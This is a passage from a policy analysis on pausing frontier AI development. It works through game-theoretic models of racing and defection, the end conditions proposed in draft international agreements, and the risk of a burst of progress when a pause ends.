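OpenAI gave something up by pausing in September, but the pause followed a security failure, and even a company with no interest in pacing might stop to fix a serious fault. Anthropic had no such incident. In November, Amodei called the company's steps a "demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants Congress to pass. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 staff to safety work.

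The delay is probably stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than Lifland's estimate of its effect, two or three days, would suggest. A signal is credible because of what the sender gives up, and Anthropic may lose customers by releasing a model later, even if research hardly slows. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

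Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that the company is using the time partly to replace components from outside suppliers. If the training run would have been late anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing by calling the delay a safety measure. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they were free to publish their findings.

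Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy responsible practices. By his own account, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. On the day he announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They agreed with much of his message, but publishing an essay costs far less than six weeks of training.

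Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which supports Westover's point that a sacrifice now is more convincing than a promise to stop later. A conditional framework becomes believable mainly after a developer or regulator has enforced it when doing so required a sacrifice. OpenAI took a step in that direction when it gave Astra its highest risk rating and accepted the extra safeguards.

### Do the companies want rules for their own benefit?

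David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks argued that compliance costs would burden large laboratories less than small companies that build models for businesses. That is plausible for audits and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily, but less so for the waiting period, because Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, which few small companies build.

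Anthropic stands to gain from a law that makes its rivals accept the delays it has already taken on. Its June call for a slowdown came when it was about to sell shares to the public. But a company that was sincerely worried would want its rivals bound too, so asking for a law reveals little about its motives. The details of the request reveal more. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. It would be strange for a company seeking easy rules to ask for either.

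The charge of self-interest would be easier to judge if Congress passed a law. No new law has followed the companies' earlier calls for rules, so they have been able to take credit for asking without having to obey any.

### Would a US pause convince China?

Lifland hopes that a pause in American AI research would show China that the United States is serious about slowing down. For that to work, Chinese leaders would have to see that the pause was real, believe that it involved a sacrifice, and take it as US government policy. A delay at one company can't meet the last condition, particularly when a White House adviser dismisses that company's proposals two days later. A government-imposed halt for every frontier developer would be a much stronger signal.

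Even then, Chinese leaders might suspect a trick. In 1974 some European biologists thought the Americans had called for a pause on recombinant DNA to protect their own lead. Parrack argues that America could use its larger supply of chips to speed up again after a pause. That argument would make a pause easier to sell in Washington, but it would also make the pause look like less of a sacrifice to Beijing. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. That combination may be justified, but a Chinese official could easily read it as a plan to stay ahead.

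## Who gains by defecting?

Anyone who agrees to hold back has to consider what the others could gain by defecting, which means doing the restrained activity, openly or secretly, while their partners keep the agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when an agreement will hold without an authority to enforce it, and when an end date or slow detection is enough to break it.

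### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose two AI developers promise each other not to train stronger models. Every year, each decides whether to hold back or race. The table gives their payoffs for the year in arbitrary units, with the first developer's payoff first.

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers choosing whether to race or hold back face a prisoner's dilemma if they meet only once. If one races alone, it gets a payoff of 5 (T) and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3 (R), and if both race, each gets 1 (P). Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

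If they meet year after year, a breach can cost the defector something. Suppose each threatens to race forever once the other has defected, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Let d, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. A developer that always holds back gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). One that defects gets T once and P every year after that, which adds up to T + dP/(1−d). Holding back is at least as good if

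R/(1−d) ≥ T + dP/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by 1−d gives R ≥ (1−d)T + dP, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these payoffs the bound is 2/4, or 0.5, so each developer keeps the promise if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

### Renewal, detection and the last year

If the parties renew a moratorium each year with probability q, and both race if they don't, future cooperation is worth less, and dq, rather than d, has to reach the bound. With d = 0.8, q = 0.6 and a bound of 0.5, dq is 0.48, so the restraint fails. It would hold if q were at least 0.625. A moratorium can therefore collapse in its first year because the parties doubt that it will be renewed.

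Slow detection has a similar effect. If a defector can collect T for L years before its rival responds, d to the power L must be at least the bound. If renewal is certain, d must be at least about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) when L = 2 and at least about 0.84 when L = 4.

A known end date is worse still. Suppose both developers know that a moratorium will end after five years and that they will race from then on. In the fifth year neither has any later cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the fourth year, so they have no later cooperation to lose then either. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first years, so the moratorium never starts. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives this as the standard result for a known number of rounds. If nobody knows which round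 will be the last, sufficiently patient players can keep cooperating.

The moratorium need not unravel if a breach still has consequences after it expires. Suppose a party that defects in the fifth year gains 2 but loses later benefits worth X at the start of year six. It has no reason to defect if dX is at least 2. With d = 0.8, X must be at least 2.5. A party that defects earlier loses more, because it also loses the rest of the moratorium.

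Those later benefits could be licences under a framework that replaces the moratorium. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes giving members of its agreement access to shared computing clusters, which would serve the same purpose. But the other parties must be willing to withhold the benefit, and they will have nothing to withhold if everyone plans to race on the first day of year six.

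This argument implies that the influenza researchers who announced a 60-day pause in 2012 would have broken it, but none is known to have done so. Part of the reason is probably that they would need the same funders and journals afterwards. People also keep promises for reasons other than advantage, which these calculations don't include.

A standing framework has no final year, so in this respect it is more stable than a fixed moratorium. A moratorium can be as stable if the parties expect a framework to follow it and expect past breaches to count against them.

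### If racing endangers everyone

So far, a developer that races alone harms only its rival. Suppose instead that if one or both developers race, there is a 10% risk of a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 30. The expected loss is 3, so every payoff falls by 3 except the one for joint restraint.

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| First races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

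Now R is greater than T. A developer that is sure its rival will hold back wants to hold back too, even without a threat of punishment. But if it expects the rival to race, it races too, since −2 is better than −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability b, holding back is worth 3b − 3(1−b) and racing is worth 2b − 2(1−b), so holding back is better if b is above 0.5. If the disaster would mean a loss of 50, a b of 0.25 is enough.

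*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, calculates how likely disaster has to be for the game to change in this way. In its model, a country that builds superintelligence alone either wins or loses control of it, and if nobody builds it, nothing happens. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk cancels the expected gain, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9, and if disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk does the same.

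The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". In his view, a side that builds in secret and succeeds wins outright, and the loser can no longer retaliate. The post is right that the harm of losing does not affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but that harm does affect how much trust the parties need. If the value of being left behind in the example drops from −3 to −7, a developer has to be 83% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, up from 50%. Ash's worry is a good reason to insist on better checks, but it doesn't rule out an agreement.

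A commenter argued that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, and so may accept a much higher risk.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line for two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which their paper defines as AI that can substitute for people on most tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to build it gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either took the fast, risky route. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a fast one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 30.

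Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, because a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic and describes players who race no matter how large the catastrophe is. The second table shows how this can happen. Once a developer expects its rival to race, the catastrophe lowers the payoff of both its options by 3, so it no longer affects the developer's choice.

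Both developers also have to believe in the danger, since one sceptic is enough to bring back the race. If one developer puts the expected loss from disaster at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the second still prefers to race alone, because that gives it 4 rather than 3. The first can foresee this and races too.

### What the racing models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1−e if a rival wins safely, so e measures the enmity between teams.

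If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't respond to what they learn.

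*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

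Whether the firms race depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's capability lowers that profit at a rate of 1. If the disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research would lower both thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 if it moved at 90% of full speed.

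In the middle range, a firm loses little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, by slowing until its rival catches up and then racing. A firm that cared only about profit would still race, but one that also gave some weight to harm outside the company might not.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because, if rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, a defector can build a lead before anyone responds. In the same example, by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.27 units of time at a constant disaster rate of 0.75, and up to about 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. Information helps here because a firm can use it to respond to a breach, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team only learns from it how close the competition is.

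Transparency can still make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can't restart once they stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

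Leaders and followers may also want different things. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all case, with the states level and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause alone only if losing control were at least about 8.9 times as bad. If one state is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to overtake it. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, but anyone can check the algebra. The paper's claim that governments increasingly see the risk is weaker, because it rests mainly on open letters, polls and summits.

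### He Jiankui's gamble

The two-player game does not fit He Jiankui's case well. Other scientists would not have punished him by editing babies themselves, so a grim trigger could not have deterred him. Only outside penalties, such as losing his job or going to prison, could have deterred him.

He Jiankui wanted fame, judging by the publicist he hired, the videos he made and the paper he hoped to publish in *Nature*. He could not become famous without disclosing what he had done, which exposed him to punishment. Suppose he valued acclaim at 10 and disgrace at −20. He would go ahead if he thought the chance of acclaim was above two-thirds. If disgrace were worth −40, the chance would have to be above 80%. A heavier penalty deters such a person, but so does a more accurate idea of how people will react, which he seems to have lacked.

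A clinic that edits embryos for wealthy clients would be harder to deter, because it would profit from payment and would not need publicity.

### What AI developers stand to gain

An AI developer can profit from a breach without disclosing anything. If it secretly trains a better model and uses that model for research, the benefit appears in its next model, and a competitor may see only that the company is doing well.

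The gains can also compound. In the first example, a defector got 5 each year until its rival responded. If a breach goes undetected for two years, the payoff might instead grow from 5 in the first year to 7 in the second. The defector may also keep a lead after its rival starts racing, and so get more than 1 a year from then on.

| What the defector gets | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
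| 5 for one year, then 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 for two years, then 1 | 0.71 |
| 5, then 7, then 1 | 0.77 |
| 5, then 7, then 2 | 0.86 |
| 5, then 7, then 3 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

The last row is what people fear when they say that the first company or country to automate AI research could win for good. Retaliation can't deter a developer that will still be better off after it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, made this argument in 2024, saying that a treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy.

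So far, though, the evidence suggests that leads don't last long. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If leads keep shrinking that fast, a defector will soon get only the ordinary racing payoff. But these observations mostly come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and a lead might last longer once AI does it.

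An agreement that works at first can also weaken over time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that research on better algorithms is harder to monitor than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control becomes more useful to a cheater. In the example, T rises every year, while R may not. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

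Abraham and colleagues add that AGI would be a one-time event that ends the game. In their repeated version, the countries can keep cooperating if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if caution benefits them more in the meantime than a mutual race. As AGI gets closer, there are fewer later rounds in which to punish a breach. A 30% chance each period that the game ends has much the same effect as a renewal chance of 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, restraint then survives if a breach is discovered after one period (0.665) but not after two (0.44). An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if the parties make it well before anyone thinks AGI is near.

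Restraint is easier when there are few leading developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, more of those resources go to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Half a dozen companies can also watch each other more easily than hundreds could. These are reasons to reach an agreement before more companies catch up, though fewer competitors would also mean more concentrated power.

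The leaders of two of these companies have described their position as an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Neither man had to act on his answer. But Anthropic's current policy has the same structure, since the company promises strong safeguards if its rivals have them and much less if they don't.

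A company and its country may be playing different games. A company can lose only what it has, while society could lose far more in a disaster. If a 10% risk of disaster threatens a company with a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1 and defecting alone still yields 4, more than the 3 for restraint. If the country would lose 30 in the same disaster, it is in the assurance game. MIRI similarly argues that firms outside an agreement stand to earn huge profits but would never have to pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has reason to bind its own companies even when they say they would hold back voluntarily.

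### Open breach and quiet defection

Under a moratorium with a clear scope, defecting means doing something plainly forbidden, such as training a model above the limit. A developer can defect from a conditional framework while appearing to comply, by running tests that are unlikely to find a danger, reading the rules narrowly so that they don't cover its project, or pressuring whoever judges the result.

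There are examples of all three, or at least of the incentives behind them. Westover warned that a company has reason to run fewer risky tests if a bad result can halt its work. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first took effect, possibly for sound reasons. He Jiankui's application went to an ethics committee whose chair had been a director of his company. AI developers mostly judge their own models, so the people judging them face pressure from colleagues who want to release the models.

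A framework reduces the temptation to break the rules openly, because developers can go ahead with safe projects. Suppose this raises the payoff for compliance from 3 to 4, while an open breach still pays 5. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain compliance then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But suppose quiet cheating pays 4.5 and takes longer to discover. If the other side takes two years to find it, the minimum is 0.38, so the framework is still easier to sustain than a moratorium whose breaches are discovered after one year. The minimum rises to 0.52 if discovery takes three years and to 0.78 if it takes eight. A framework is therefore more stable than a moratorium only if somebody can detect bad tests and strained readings of the rules fairly quickly.

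Detection also has to be accurate. Honest developers sometimes run poor tests, and two reviewers can disagree about the same safety case. If every suspected breach ended the agreement, mistakes would end it too. A 40% chance of a false alarm each year would have the same effect as a renewal chance of 0.6, which was too low in the first example. The parties will probably forgive doubtful cases to avoid this, and a developer that expects forgiveness can cheat a little more each time. Smaller penalties, such as a delay or a compulsory retest, would let the parties respond to doubtful cases without ending the agreement.

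Parties can quietly defect from a moratorium too if its scope is vague, as the dispute over NIH's funding of the Wuhan experiments shows. A cap on computing for capabilities research has the same weakness, but a halt to all frontier training is much harder to defect from quietly.

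## When should a pause end?

Most people who propose limits on AI development describe the limit in detail but say little about how it should end. Governments will want to know this before they sign, because a limit that ends too early may achieve nothing, and one that never ends gives up the benefits of stronger AI. A limit could end on a fixed date, when the members meet a condition, or when they later decide to end it. Individual members could also withdraw.

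Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares these options for an agreement between the NATO countries and China. The agreement caps the computing power used for any one training run, and no member can physically switch off another's data centres. Members can relax the agreement in steps by raising the cap, or end it altogether.

### Four criteria for an exit

Finke judges each type of exit by four criteria:

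- Accuracy: does the restriction end when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to game the rule?
- Verifiability: can every member tell whether the time has come?
- Sovereignty: can a government still get out if it changes its mind?
- Precedent: have earlier treaties used this type of exit, and did it work?

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

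| Type of exit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
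| Conditions left for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the actual risk. The only exit condition that Finke rates high for accuracy is preparedness, by which Finke means safety research together with society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between fixing dates and setting a condition. In the model, nobody knows in advance how much protection a month of safety research provides. If a rule fixes the dates, this uncertainty affects the level of risk but not the length of the delay. Under a cap on monthly risk, the delay is about 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. These figures rest on the AI Futures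 Project's judgements rather than on measurements, but a government that chooses a condition can't also promise an end date.

Preparedness is also hard to measure. Finke describes one possible test, in which people are paid to try to make a model produce harmful output. In one such experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours and none got past the safeguards on all ten test questions. In a challenge open to the public, several people managed it within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have ended too early, so a "medium" rating for verifiability looks too high.

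The other conditions are easier to check but also easier to manipulate. If the pause ends after a year without AI incidents, anyone who wants to prolong it could cause one on purpose. A year without incidents involving today's models is also weak evidence about stronger ones. If the pause can end only when a global AI project exists, a country whose membership is essential can prolong it by refusing to join.

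### What earlier treaties did

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None included conditions under which its purpose would count as achieved and its restrictions would end. Their exit rules mostly cover members that want to leave before the treaty's purpose is achieved.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It was to last at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date allowed. Several members had already violated it, openly or in spirit. The date let a government that wanted more warships leave without having to show that they were safe or necessary, though it didn't cause the distrust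 between the members.

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a more hopeful example. It mainly committed its members to research and put off deciding what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, and no country has left either treaty. Finke would reverse the order for AI, with members accepting limits first and working out the exit conditions afterwards, because AI moves too fast to go unrestricted while people study it. That seems sensible, though the ozone negotiators could rely on scientists' measurements of the ozone layer, and nobody has a comparable measure of danger from AI.

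### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write exit conditions that cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The members must then accept the conditions, so the organisation can't impose ones that most of them find too lax or too strict. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

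A member may also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not allow withdrawal at all.

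The plan is weakest when members disagree. As Finke describes it, a government that wants to race only has to reject the proposed conditions and refuse an extension, even if the new organisation has found AI to be as dangerous as ever. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions, which would stop a single small country from blocking them. This change would not help against the United States or China, since any such group would include both.

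### A pause with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite default. Its ban on large training runs lasts until the members change it. They meet every three years to review it, but an amendment needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body can adjust definitions and methods unless the council vetoes the change.

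| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited |
| Who settles the exit conditions | A new organisation proposes them and members accept or reject them | The Executive Council |
| If members can't agree | The agreement can end | The ban continues |
| Notice before leaving | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a leaving country gives up | Nothing specified | Its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

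Such a pause could last forever, even after people had dealt with the dangers. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, established agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build AI carefully. But they leave the details open, and the draft's articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. The first condition may also be very hard to meet during the ban. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in more capable models, which the agreement would prevent anyone from training.

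They don't want a permanent ban, and the last stage of their plan is building superintelligence safely. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders can always shorten a long halt if a shorter one turns out to be acceptable. This is a good argument for a long agreement if both leading powers judge the evidence honestly. It is less convincing if one power benefits from the halt, for example because it was behind when the halt began. That country could refuse to shorten it regardless of the evidence.

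Scher and colleagues' exit terms for a single country are much harsher than Finke's. A country that wants to leave must cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from arms control treaties. It must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during its 12 months' notice, and if it later tries to build superintelligence, other members may sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after which sanctions failed to stop its weapons programme. However, a government that would lose its chips by giving notice may prefer to cheat instead. Finke warns more generally that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

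### The restart problem

The overhang Leicht warned about is a particular danger if AI companies know when a pause will end, because they can stockpile chips, data and algorithms for that day. A known end date also gives lobbyists a deadline to work towards. Finke rates fixed dates low on accuracy partly for these reasons.

Tom Davidson estimated the size of such a burst in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*. In that scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back software improvements but let the world keep building data centres, because the extra computing power could help make AI safer. Davidson estimates that computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about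 five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, that progress would be 25 times as fast (5 × 5) as without the plan, and in 2040 about 600 times. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

Unused algorithms can accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately start using all the forbidden methods.

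Nobody has tested these projections, because the AI pauses so far have lasted days or weeks. How much the burst matters also depends on what would have happened without a pause. Davidson points out that if uncontrolled AI progress was almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress slow, and the risk was 10%, the stockpile could make things much worse.

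Gan's model offers some reassurance about a shorter pause. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company restarts with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. But a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model stays in use during the pause. The result assumes that the danger of training new models rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. Gan accepts that the restart could add risk if faster progress also gives developers less time to notice and fix problems, as people who worry about a burst of progress after a pause think it does.

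Growing stocks of chips also make a pause harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country that is six months behind the leader and secretly resumes work. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stopped. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap in ability hasn't changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. The payoffs are invented, so the dates are only illustrations, but the time to respond would shrink in any pause that let computing power keep growing.

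### Would a gradual restart help?

Finke proposes raising the cap in stages to address the restart problem. Suppose companies' computing power doubles every six months during a five-year pause, growing to about 1,000 times its original level. If the cap were lifted all at once, the next training run could be 1,000 times as large as the last one before the pause. If members instead raised the cap tenfold each year, the same increase would take three years, and testers could examine the new models at each stage.

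This works less well for algorithms. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If companies saved up five years of improvements and used them on the first day after a pause, a training run under the old cap could produce the same ability as one 243 times as large (3⁵) before the pause. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. Members could also lower the cap before the restart, or base it on what models can do, though abilities are harder to measure than computing power.

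A gradual restart also requires members to still be cooperating, so it can manage a planned ending but doesn't help if the agreement collapses, which may be the greater danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a forum post by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, the chance would be about 29% within five years.

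Plan A tries to deal with a collapse by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so in a collapse each would have to destroy its own data centres to keep the other from seizing them. Davidson doubts that governments would do this, because by then the data centres, chip factories and robots could make up most of the economy. He leans towards limiting the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly.

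Limiting chips has drawbacks. Software is easier to steal than data centres, and models that gain ability from extra computing power may be easier to supervise than ones built with cleverer methods. But Davidson is right that his approach is easier to reverse. A government can allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to get rid of thousands of data centres once companies had built them. Limiting chips would also preserve the time to respond in Gan's model.

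### What has to happen during the pause

Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time also divides people who want a pause. The author of the forum post on Plan A argues that a well-managed five-year slowdown could reduce the risk much more than a badly managed ten-year one, and gives three ways to use the time well:

1. Get as much help with safety research as possible from AI models that people can still control.
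2. Study the kind of AI that will actually become dangerous. Safety work done before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would mostly have been wasted.
3. Accept less efficient models if they are safer, such as ones that reason in text that people can read.

The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-managed years under Plan A, 50% after ten years of simple computing limits, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and Plan A is his own group's plan. Scher and colleagues would dispute the 95% estimate in particular. They argue that models capable enough to solve the hard alignment problems may be too dangerous to build, and that weaker ones may not be able to help. The two plans differ mainly on whether to keep training stronger models during the slowdown.

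How long a pause needs to last depends heavily on the quality of the safety research done during it. In Gan's example, the final model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap on risk allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole process takes about 17. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 Gan allows before a rival could overtake. A pause agreed without a research plan could easily end before the work is done. BioCentury's editors criticized the 2019 moratorium on heritable editing for lacking such a plan.

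Some of the work during a pause isn't technical. Scher and colleagues want governments to use a halt to prepare for mass unemployment and to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Somebody also has to write the conditions for ending the pause, and Finke's proposal has the advantage of assigning that job to a particular organisation from the start.

### Are five or ten years right for AI?

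In 2019, scientists called for a five-year moratorium on heritable gene editing, and in 2025 for a ten-year one. Those lengths suit a field in which evidence comes slowly, because researchers have to study embryos and animals, and doctors would have to follow any children born with edited genes for decades.

AI can change much more in five years than gene editing can. In March 2019 OpenAI's strongest language model was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Five years later, GPT-4 had been out for a year. Nobody in 2019 could have written useful exit conditions for GPT-4, which is a good reason to settle the conditions for ending an AI pause during the pause itself.

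Heritable editing also has no serious restart problem. Laboratories can improve their methods during a moratorium, but those improvements make the first treatments safer, and clinics would still treat one couple at a time. An AI company, however, could use ten years' worth of new chips in its first training run after a pause.

Institutions are slow in both fields. The scientific panel proposed for heritable editing in 2020 still doesn't seem to exist, and the latest US policy on dangerous virus research came more than ten months late. Finke's new organisation would have to recruit experts whom both Washington and Beijing trust, then get both governments to accept its conditions, and five years is not a long time to do that.

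AI therefore needs a pause that gives slow institutions enough time and is reviewed often enough to keep up with the technology. Scher and colleagues chose reviews every three years because AI changes quickly, and say the interval may need to be shorter. In Gan's example, three years is too long. Even if monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 32 months, four months before the first review.

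## Could an AI pause be adopted and checked across borders?

As of early December 2026, no major government has publicly backed a pause in frontier AI development. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has offered to slow down. If they did, each would want to check that the other had too. Inspectors could count chips fairly well with existing methods, but would have much more trouble finding out what the chips were being used for.

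### Washington

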